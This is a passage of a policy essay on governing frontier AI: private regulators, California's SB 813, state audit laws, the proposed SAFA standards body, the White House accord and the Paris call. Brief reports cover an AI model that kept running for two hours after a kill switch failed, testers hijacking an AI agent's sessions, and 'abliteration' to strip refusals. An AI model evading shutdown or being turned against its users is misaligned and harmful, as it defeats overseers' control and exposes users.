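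One objection is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator, and that private regulators will lower their standards to win customers. Similarly, bond sellers before the 2008 financial crisis could in effect shop for the rating they wanted, as Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. She wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators, so that no developer pays its own evaluator.

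Defenders of private regulation rely mainly on the government's power to revoke the licence of a regulator that overlooks violations. The regulator's certificates would then be worthless to the developers that bought them, so developers would have some reason to avoid a regulator with a bad reputation. Unlike Ball's voluntary plan, Hadfield and Clark's plan also prevents a developer from leaving the system altogether.

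These safeguards work if the government can tell a lenient regulator from a strict one. For self-driving cars it could compare deaths per mile. For catastrophic risk it might see no difference for decades. Suppose the government wants each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe to stay below 1 in 1,000 a year, but one private regulator lets it rise to 1 in 100. If that regulator oversees five developers for ten years, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is:

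0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60%.

Under a strict regulator the chance would be about 95%, so the lenient regulator would probably have a clean record each time its licence came up for renewal. The government could still catch fraud or missing paperwork, but to catch leniency it would have to test the models itself or check the regulator's methods in detail. That would require much of the expertise the private regulators were supposed to supply.

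### SB 813 from 2025 to 2026

SB 813 started in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. In March its sponsor, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan much like Ball's. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, backed the bill.

The new text let the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" (MROs) for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would submit a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A designated MRO would certify models that met its own requirements and decertify those that stopped meeting them.

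Certification would have helped developers defend themselves in court. For example, a patient injured when criminals used a certified model to attack a hospital might sue the developer. Under the March 2025 text, certification would have been an affirmative defence, so the developer could have defeated the claim by showing that the model was certified at the time. The May text weakened this to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which the patient could have overcome with evidence that the developer had been careless. Under the May text, the Attorney General would also have had to set minimum requirements for the MROs' plans and rules on their conflicts of interest. These changes answered part of the objection about lenient regulators, but the Senate's appropriations committee held the bill on May 23, 2025, according to Plural's *SB 813* (2025).

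McNerney brought the bill back in January 2026 without the legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) compares the versions and shows that responsibility for the standards then moved to the state and later mostly moved back.

| Version | Who would set the requirements | Who would oversee the private bodies | Effect of certification or audit in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private MROs | Attorney General | A defence to liability |
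| May 2025 | Private MROs, within minimum requirements for their plans | Attorney General | A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Private IVOs, through their own plans | A new state commission | No special protection |
| June 2026 | The state commission | The state commission | No special protection |
| Signed September 2026 | Nobody has to set any for models; IVOs propose their own methods | Government Operations Agency | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

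The June 2026 text was the most ambitious about standards. It created a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, with seats for AI companies, academia, civil society, workers, the accounting profession and the Attorney General. The commission would write a "minimum compliance standard" to determine whether a model met state law and an "advanced safety standard" to determine whether it went well beyond what the law required. Independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise, would apply the advanced standard.

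One criterion for the advanced tier was whether a model's level of risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, its likely misuse, the people affected and the severity of the harm. The commission would have had to turn this into a test auditors could apply, which would have made a public body partly responsible for deciding how much risk was acceptable. The standards would still have been voluntary, and nobody would have been liable merely for failing to meet one.

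### The arguments over a state commission

Before the Assembly committee's July 1 hearing, supporters told it that California needed somebody to define what counts as a good test and a qualified tester. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that technical requirements written into a statute could become obsolete before they took effect, while a standing commission could keep revising them. The group also liked the upper tier because it would give developers a credible way to prove they exceeded the minimum. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, described a division of work similar to Hadfield and Clark's, with the state choosing the outcomes and independent experts verifying them.

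The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough to set standards for health care, finance, infrastructure and every other use of AI. It pointed out that established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The NRC's five commissioners don't need to be experts on welds because they have engineers on staff and a code from ASME to start from. California's commission would have needed staff too, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested adding them and letting working groups prepare the standards.

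The Chamber's stronger complaint was that the bill didn't say whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rule-making procedure, which includes public comment and review by the courts. A standard that could influence lawsuits should go through that process. Encode, an advocacy group that wanted to support the bill, worried that the governor would control the commission by appointing most of its members. McNerney agreed to let the leaders of each house of the legislature fill one seat.

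TechNet, a technology trade association, feared conflicting state standards, since Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own schemes. That worry is reasonable for hiring software or medical tools but less persuasive for catastrophic risk, because no national or international body has yet written a detailed standard for California to contradict.

Business groups had earlier argued against compulsory audits on the grounds that standards were lacking. In a letter about AB 1405, a related bill, the Chamber, TechNet and two other associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it had no comprehensive standards. The committee's staff thought this gap was the main reason California had never passed an audit requirement, despite several attempts. In August the Business Software Alliance argued for the opposite order in its letter *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial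 Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), saying the state should decide which uses of AI needed audits before it started designating auditors. If the legislature accepted both arguments, it could neither require audits first nor set up the auditing system first.

Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and both tiers of standards, which was much of what the opponents wanted. The legislature gave its final approval six days later.

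### What the signed law does

Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and procedures for suspending one. In writing the criteria, the agency must "identify and consider" existing standards from governments, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies. But the criteria are for judging auditors, and the law doesn't require anyone to write or adopt a minimum standard for AI models.

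Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant qualifies. The private auditors therefore do much of the drafting, as the MROs would have done in 2025. The agency also has to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts to work on the "identification of standards", and report their findings to the legislature. The groups could produce something like a common standard, though nobody would have to follow it.

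Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make them liable. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter" is relevant to the case without settling it. A judge or jury could weigh the audit alongside other evidence, such as test results and company emails. The clause could matter in cases like the one Attorney General Rob Bonta brought against OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents.

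The Business Software Alliance pointed out that this clause gives weight to "identified" standards, but the law has no clear procedure for identifying one. If the agency cites ISO/IEC 42001 in its criteria for auditors, a developer with an audit against that standard will claim the benefit. An injured person will reply that the agency was only describing what auditors should know. A court will have to decide, unless the agency publishes an official list first.

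The alliance also thought that companies would feel pressure to buy audits as a defence against lawsuits, which it saw as a problem. For catastrophic risk, that pressure may be the law's most useful effect, because companies need some reason to join a voluntary scheme, though its usefulness depends on the audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. After Newsom signed the new laws, OpenAI, a member of the alliance, called them a step in the right direction, though it would prefer a federal requirement.

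### The register of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the same day. SB 813 lets the state recognise especially capable auditors, while AB 1405 sets rules for everyone who sells certain AI audits in California. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls and systems a company needs in order to comply with state law.

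A registered auditor must give the client a signed report, and cannot take work if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. The public can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. State-licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules because the California Board of Accountancy supervises them.

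The legislature softened the bill's limits on auditors working for their clients. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars an auditor from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor can therefore seek a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, and the hope of getting one may affect the audit report.

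The register lists the auditors a developer may hire but doesn't define what they should consider safe. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 would still compare the developer's conduct with the developer's own framework. Running the register could also be expensive. The agency estimated that a 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

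### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois went further with SB 315, which its legislature passed in May 2026. Like California's law, it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a framework. From 2028, it will also require them to hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

The auditor can see any material reasonably necessary for the audit, and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. In the report, the auditor describes any important deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report also explains the audit's methods and how the auditor handled conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, and the developer publishes a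 summary.

Auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase borrowed from accounting. In accounting, auditing standards cover how to conduct an audit, including planning the work, gathering evidence and staying independent. Financial auditors judge whether a company's accounts are right using a separate set of rules, generally accepted accounting principles, which a private board writes and the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognises. Frontier AI has no equivalent of those principles, so AI auditors will have only the statute and the developer's own framework to judge the results against.

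In the biology trial imagined earlier, a developer's managers might decide that a gain of five percentage points is not "significant" help. The auditor can check that the trial happened, that the right people made the decision and that the company recorded its reasons. But neither the law nor the framework sets a number that the auditor could use to show the managers were wrong.

The audit is still worth having. California's Attorney General may never learn that a developer skipped a test, but an Illinois auditor with access to the records probably will. INPO's inspectors found bad management at Peach Bottom long before anything forced its owner to change. In Illinois, officials would have a written report to act on. The audit will be most useful where frameworks contain dates, named tests and specific security measures, so developers have another reason to leave those details out unless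 the legislature or someone else sets a minimum.

### New York's lost prohibition

New York nearly gave its courts a standard independent of the developer's framework. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a company from deploying a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Attorney General would have had to convince a court that a risk was unreasonable, and developers would gradually have learned from the rulings how much risk the law allowed. This process would have been slow and uncertain, and the first useful ruling might have come only after a disaster.

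Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the prohibition and brought the rest of the Act close to SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so from then New York will also mostly check developers' conduct against their own frameworks.

New York added a more active regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee large developers and publish yearly reports. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies that are reluctant to share information, but it will have to find AI expertise elsewhere.

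### California reconsiders

Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up its implementation. The order moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 1, 2027, and gave the agency until December 1, 2027, to complete key work on the auditor register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. It also called for expert advice by November 16, 2026, on whether frontier developers should have independent auditors in their laboratories. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* adds that the experts were to consider whether outside verifiers should check the safety documents that developers file, using standards that an IVO considers adequate.

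Newsom released the group's recommendations on November 18. Its four members were Hadfield, the former White House officials Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, and Rob Reich of Stanford University. Their recommendations went well beyond the law Newsom had signed in September. The group recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the governor's announcement in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It also recommended compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

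Under the group's plan, California would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that state officials might also assign auditors to developers, which would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. The group wants state standards to draw on national and international ones. It also recommended that developers report critical incidents within 48 hours and that the state be able to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

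This is closer to Hadfield and Clark's original idea than any version of SB 813 was, because the government would set the requirements and every developer would have to accept oversight. It would also restore the state standards that legislators had removed in August, but make them binding on every AI company instead of voluntary.

The recommendations need legislation, which lawmakers can introduce once they return to Sacramento on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Both should be easier to enact than baseline standards, because the state can demand a report or stop a model that is already causing harm without specifying how safe every model must be.

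## The proposed US standards body and the White House accord

California's advisers want binding standards, but these would apply in only one state. Congress has not passed a national law on frontier AI, so in 2026 federal officials and the largest developers turned to voluntary testing, a White House accord and a plan for a private standards body. None of these has yet produced a test that a model must pass.

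### Federal testing without a pass mark

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Department of Commerce, tests frontier models for the federal government. It started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its current name in June 2025. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in August 2024.

The testing can be useful. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Its testers combined the flaws with a known way of hijacking AI agents and could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. But CAISI had no power to keep the product off the market, and there was no official pass mark for it to apply.

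In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on giving the government voluntary access to advanced models before release. That same month, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A company that can lose its main products for weeks has a commercial reason to want written criteria, regardless of its views on safety.

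That June, Amodei proposed a federal agency modelled on the FAA. It would put the burden of proof on developers, as the FAA does on aircraft manufacturers. It would also need rules to certify models against, which the FAA built up over decades. The FAA leaves much of its checking to manufacturers' own employees.

### Hassabis's plan becomes SAFA

In July Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a new US organisation to test the most powerful models before their public release. It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, which is an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members. He gave the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. He wanted federal backing but expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive specialists and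 a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The White House considered something similar and drafted an executive order, but the order stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new regulation. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information.

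On September 15 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

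According to 李's summary, SAFA would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources for the job and wanted to add to its tests, but they had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

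The group was also discussing who might run SAFA. The names included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was among the possible scientific advisers. The working group had not yet contacted everyone on the list.

Nearly all of this rests on The Information's unnamed sources. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, repeated the main points but noted that her publication, The Next Web, had not verified them. In October one news aggregator claimed that SAFA had formally launched, but nobody has corroborated this. As of early December 2026, SAFA was still a plan.

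### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit with far more legal power than most private bodies. In 1938 Congress let brokers form associations that would regulate their members under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered with the SEC as one of these associations the next year. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA.

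Brokers could originally stay out of NASD and deal with the SEC directly. Congress ended that option in 1983, and a firm that sells securities to the public now generally has to belong to FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, which employ over 600,000 registered brokers.

FINRA charges its members fees based on their income, staff and trading. It raises more than $1 billion a year this way and does not rely on Congress for a budget.

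FINRA drafts a rule, usually asks for public comment, and files it with the SEC. The SEC publishes the proposal, holds its own comment period, and approves the rule only if it is consistent with federal securities law. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide but can extend the process to 240 days. Some changes, including many fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, although the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also amend or delete FINRA's existing rules.

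This can be slow even for a simple rule. In October 2015 FINRA asked for comments on a rule that would let brokers temporarily hold a payment from an older customer's account if they suspected someone was exploiting the customer. It filed the rule a year later, the SEC approved it in February 2017, and brokers could use it from February 2018. A frontier developer would have replaced its best model several times in those 28 months.

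**Discipline.** Suppose a broker makes pointless trades in a retired customer's account to earn commissions. FINRA's staff can demand the records and question the broker under oath. If the staff file a complaint, a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry hear the case. They can fine the broker, suspend him or bar him from working for any member firm, which would in effect end his career.

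The broker can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can penalise it for failing to enforce the law.

Two levels of supervision can miss the same fraud. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit before the SEC sued him in February 2009. FINRA's own review found that its predecessor, NASD, had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The SEC's inspector general found that some SEC staff had suspected a Ponzi scheme since 1997.

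### FINRA, Hassabis's plan and SAFA compared

| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan, July 2026 | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public | Developers of the most powerful models | Undecided |
| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Who writes the rules | FINRA, after public comment | The new body | SAFA |
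| What the government does | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | Backs and oversees the body | Nothing planned |
| Who checks | FINRA's examiners | The new body, by testing models before release | Outside testers and certified auditors, possibly SAFA as well |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bars, with appeals | Would depend on its legal form | No powers set out |

SAFA's founders have copied the FINRA model, at least in outline, by having the industry fund the body and draft its standards, but they left out what makes FINRA's rules binding. A broker that leaves FINRA has to stop selling to the public, whereas a developer that left SAFA could keep selling its models, just as DNA suppliers can operate outside the IGSC. Like SAFA, INPO had no penalties of its own, but it was backed by the NRC, a federal regulator.

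SAFA's standards might still gain some legal force through the states. California's SB 53 already requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and SAFA could write those practices. If SAFA publishes before California's May 2027 deadline for its auditor criteria, its standards may be the most detailed industry standards available for the state to consider. Courts could also consider them, even in a case against a company that never joined SAFA.

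For that reason, who sits on SAFA's committees matters even if the body itself cannot punish anyone.

### Who would control the standards

People worried about capture expect the founders to write standards they already meet. They have a good example in NASD, whose dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar in the 1990s. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that in 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks they studied, dealers almost never used odd eighths. Avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5. Someone who bought and then sold 1,000 shares paid the dealers at least $250 instead of $125.

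The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that dealers had coordinated their quotes and that NASD, which they heavily influenced, had failed to police them. It censured NASD and made it spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. FINRA's by-laws now require more public members than industry members on its board. SAFA could adopt the same rule, and several of its possible leaders come from outside the companies. But the SEC forced NASD to change, and nobody would have that power over SAFA.

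Its small size would also be a problem. If three companies split the budget equally, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a third of it. No single broker has nearly that much leverage over FINRA.

Supporters can reply that the companies have the experts, the models and the computing power, so a body without them would write worse standards. That is true, and it is why most of the private bodies in earlier sections relied on industry volunteers. It justifies giving developers a large part in the drafting, but it doesn't explain why they should also have the final vote. ASME, by contrast, limits how many votes any one interest can hold, and the NRC can still reject ASME's standards.

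In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a few executives and officials are making these decisions in private, without the public. She cites a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation, and argues that any new structure should be representative, transparent and accountable. A committee can't use a poll to work out how to test a model for biological weapons, but a poll is relevant to how much danger the public will accept. SAFA would weaken public control less if it wrote test methods and let legislators set the acceptable level of risk. That separation is difficult if, as reported, SAFA's job includes interpreting the companies' safety promises, because those promises contain the companies' own thresholds.

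### Developers of open models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. A rule that seems neutral can exclude these developers. For example, SAFA might require every developer to monitor users and cut off anyone who tries to make a pathogen. OpenAI could comply because its users reach the model through its own servers, but the developer of an open model cannot monitor or cut off someone running a copy on their own computer.

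In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. 李 reports that some people in the industry similarly worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry for open-model developers.

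The Information's sources expected Meta and many open-model developers to be outside SAFA's first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. These developers could then face standards they had no say in.

Keeping open models permanently exempt would be a mistake, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. A performance-based rule would be fairer than a monitoring requirement. It could require every developer to show that its model doesn't give a novice more than a set amount of help with a weapon, even after an attacker has modified it in ways that its release makes possible. A developer could pass by removing dangerous knowledge from the model or by controlling access. Open developers would still find the rule harder to meet, but the difficulty would come from the added risk of open release.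 As with every performance-based rule in this field, someone would first have to work out how to measure the result.

### Antitrust law and public power

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and standards committees have no general exemption. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME, which writes the boiler code, liable for the actions of volunteers on one of its subcommittees, although ASME had not approved them. A company called Hydrolevel had developed a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at its main competitor, who was vice-chairman of the subcommittee, helped write a letter asking ASME about that kind of device. The subcommittee's chairman answered in a way that made Hydrolevel's product sound unsafe, and the competitor's sales staff showed the answer to customers.

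A public agency's supervision can protect a private body's rules from antitrust claims. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone links to two Texas dealers, without giving the dealers a hearing or an explanation. The Supreme Court allowed the dealers' antitrust claim, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court allowed the exchange's members to fix their commissions because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates. Fixing them would normally be a plain antitrust violation.

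SAFA's founders have weakened their antitrust position by dropping federal oversight. An agreement on how to test for biological weapons should be fairly safe, since courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its effect on competition. An agreement to delay or limit new models is much riskier, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products.

Amodei asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He thought people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. His suspicion is fair, but it is a better reason to keep the waiver narrow and supervised than to refuse one. Officials could attend the meetings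 and limit the waiver to listed safety subjects.

Federal supervision also raises a constitutional question, because courts limit how much public power Congress can give to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else in their district. Four years later, it upheld a new coal law under which industry boards proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

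FINRA generally fits the second pattern, but not in every respect. It tried to expel Alpine Securities, a small Utah broker, under a fast procedure that let the expulsion take effect before SEC review. In November 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the expulsion until the SEC could review it, because Alpine would probably win its argument that a private body cannot make such a decision alone. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company calculates the charges, because the company works under the Federal Communications Commission, which makes the final decisions.

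SAFA does not face this problem yet, because a voluntary body exercises no public power. If Congress wanted to make SAFA's standards binding, the coal cases suggest that SAFA could propose them, while a federal agency could approve or change them and review any serious penalty before it took effect. That agency would need enough technical staff to evaluate SAFA's proposals. Approval by officials who cannot judge the tests might satisfy a court, but it would do little to prevent capture.

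### Meta's opposition

Meta opposes coordination altogether. Zuckerberg thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, with no public or private body governing them all, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He argues that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace.

Chauncey Starr made much the same argument about nuclear companies after Three Mile Island. Developers have a lot to lose, but a company can lose no more than it is worth, and a catastrophe can do far more damage than that to other people. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion plans a release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion. It would have a financial reason to spend up to $1 billion on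 preventing the catastrophe, even though spending up to $20 billion would be worthwhile for everyone else.

Zuckerberg's position is stronger as a warning against letting a single private group set the standards. If SAFA's founders all misjudged the same danger, a common standard would spread their mistake, whereas companies working separately might make different ones. A standard can reduce this problem by setting a minimum and letting companies add their own tests. That would not satisfy Meta, but the company did agree to some shared commitments at the White House a few days after the SAFA plan became public.

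### The accord of September 29

On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a voluntary accord. It is called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company mostly polices itself under the accord, as the Associated Press wrote in its headline, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump, however, told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. His description would much better fit Elon Musk's earlier suggestion that competitors test one another's models before release.

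The accord has four layers of control. The company adopts internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team and an external auditor each check model safety, and an independent board committee reviews whether the company is keeping to the accord.

Fladgate describes an incident on September 20 in which an automated kill switch failed and an AI model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Under the accord, the internal controls should detect the model's behaviour, and the internal team should find out why the switch failed. The external auditor could check their work, and the board committee could ask whether management had fixed the fault. These checks would be useful, but the accord has no technical criteria for how quickly a company must be able to stop a model, how often a kill switch may fail in tests,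 or which failures should prevent a release. One company might therefore accept a two-hour delay that another would treat as a serious breach.

The four layers resemble the controls large companies use for their accounts, with managers, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But the accord, like the Illinois audit law, has no equivalent of accounting principles.

On December 3 officials met the six companies to discuss deadlines. CNA lists the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

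| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for a first compliance review by the independent board committee |

The order is awkward because an auditor who starts work on December 31 may have to wait a month for the minimum standards, and the board committee may meet on the day the company finishes them. The committee could then check that the standards exist but would have no evidence of whether they worked. The board review is also only an aim, while the White House described the minimum standards as a commitment.

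The White House called these "minimum internal standards", so each company can apparently write its own. If the companies published their six sets of standards, outsiders could at least compare them, and the strictest might become a model for the rest. The accord would be even more useful if the companies gave all six auditors the same list of tests, which SAFA could write.

No law requires a company to meet these dates. A company that falsely told the public it had complied could face an FTC case for deception, or a penalty under California's SB 53 if the statement was about catastrophic risk and materially false. A company that openly missed a deadline would mainly risk embarrassment. Trump has called the accord morally binding and dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", so the companies have little reason to expect pressure from him if they are late.

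### The Paris call

Some of the same companies made a broader promise in Paris on November 9. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Élysée, President Macron's office, commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, which "common technical standards" and shared evaluation tools would support. The participants also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test methods and stress-test results.

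A standard reporting format would be useful even before anyone agreed on a pass mark. In the biology trial imagined earlier, three companies would judge the same result by three different criteria. If each had to publish the same basic figures, such as the success rates with the new model, the previous model and no AI, a reader could apply all three criteria to every company.

News reports disagreed about who signed. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counted six countries and ten companies. The official text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted the next day, lists nine of each:

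- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The declaration stayed open to new signatures, so governments may have joined after BetaKit's count. That would not explain why the Dutch list has one fewer company. The United States and China are absent from both lists. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris. Google, one of SAFA's three founders, has not made the Paris promise of common standards.

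Cohere signed the Paris text two months after Gomez had complained about who gets to write the rules. The text accommodates open models more than SAFA's reported plan does. It recognises the danger of "abliteration", altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but also the value of open models for research and safety. Developers' promise to be able to shut down operations covers only those "within their control", so a company with an open model can honestly make it.

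The promises on checking are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation that is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that now lets outsiders test very little could argue that it already complies. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, but those authorities have not yet set a pass mark for dangerous capabilities. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

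### A limit based on perplexity

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers agree not to train models beyond common limits until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His proposal was closer to a technical specification. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026), the limits could rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

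If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually come next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4) = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a common limit would set a floor.

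Two inspectors testing the same model on the same secret text would get the same perplexity, but they could disagree about what counts as "significantly help". However, perplexity measures general ability and is only loosely related to danger. The standard would also have to correct for differences in how models divide text into pieces. Developers can make a model much better at hacking through later training or better tools without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Pachocki wants other measurements as well. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

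Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. Such an agreement would be much harder to defend under antitrust law than shared test methods, because the companies would be promising not to build better products. It would therefore need either the waiver that Ferguson distrusts or an act of Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

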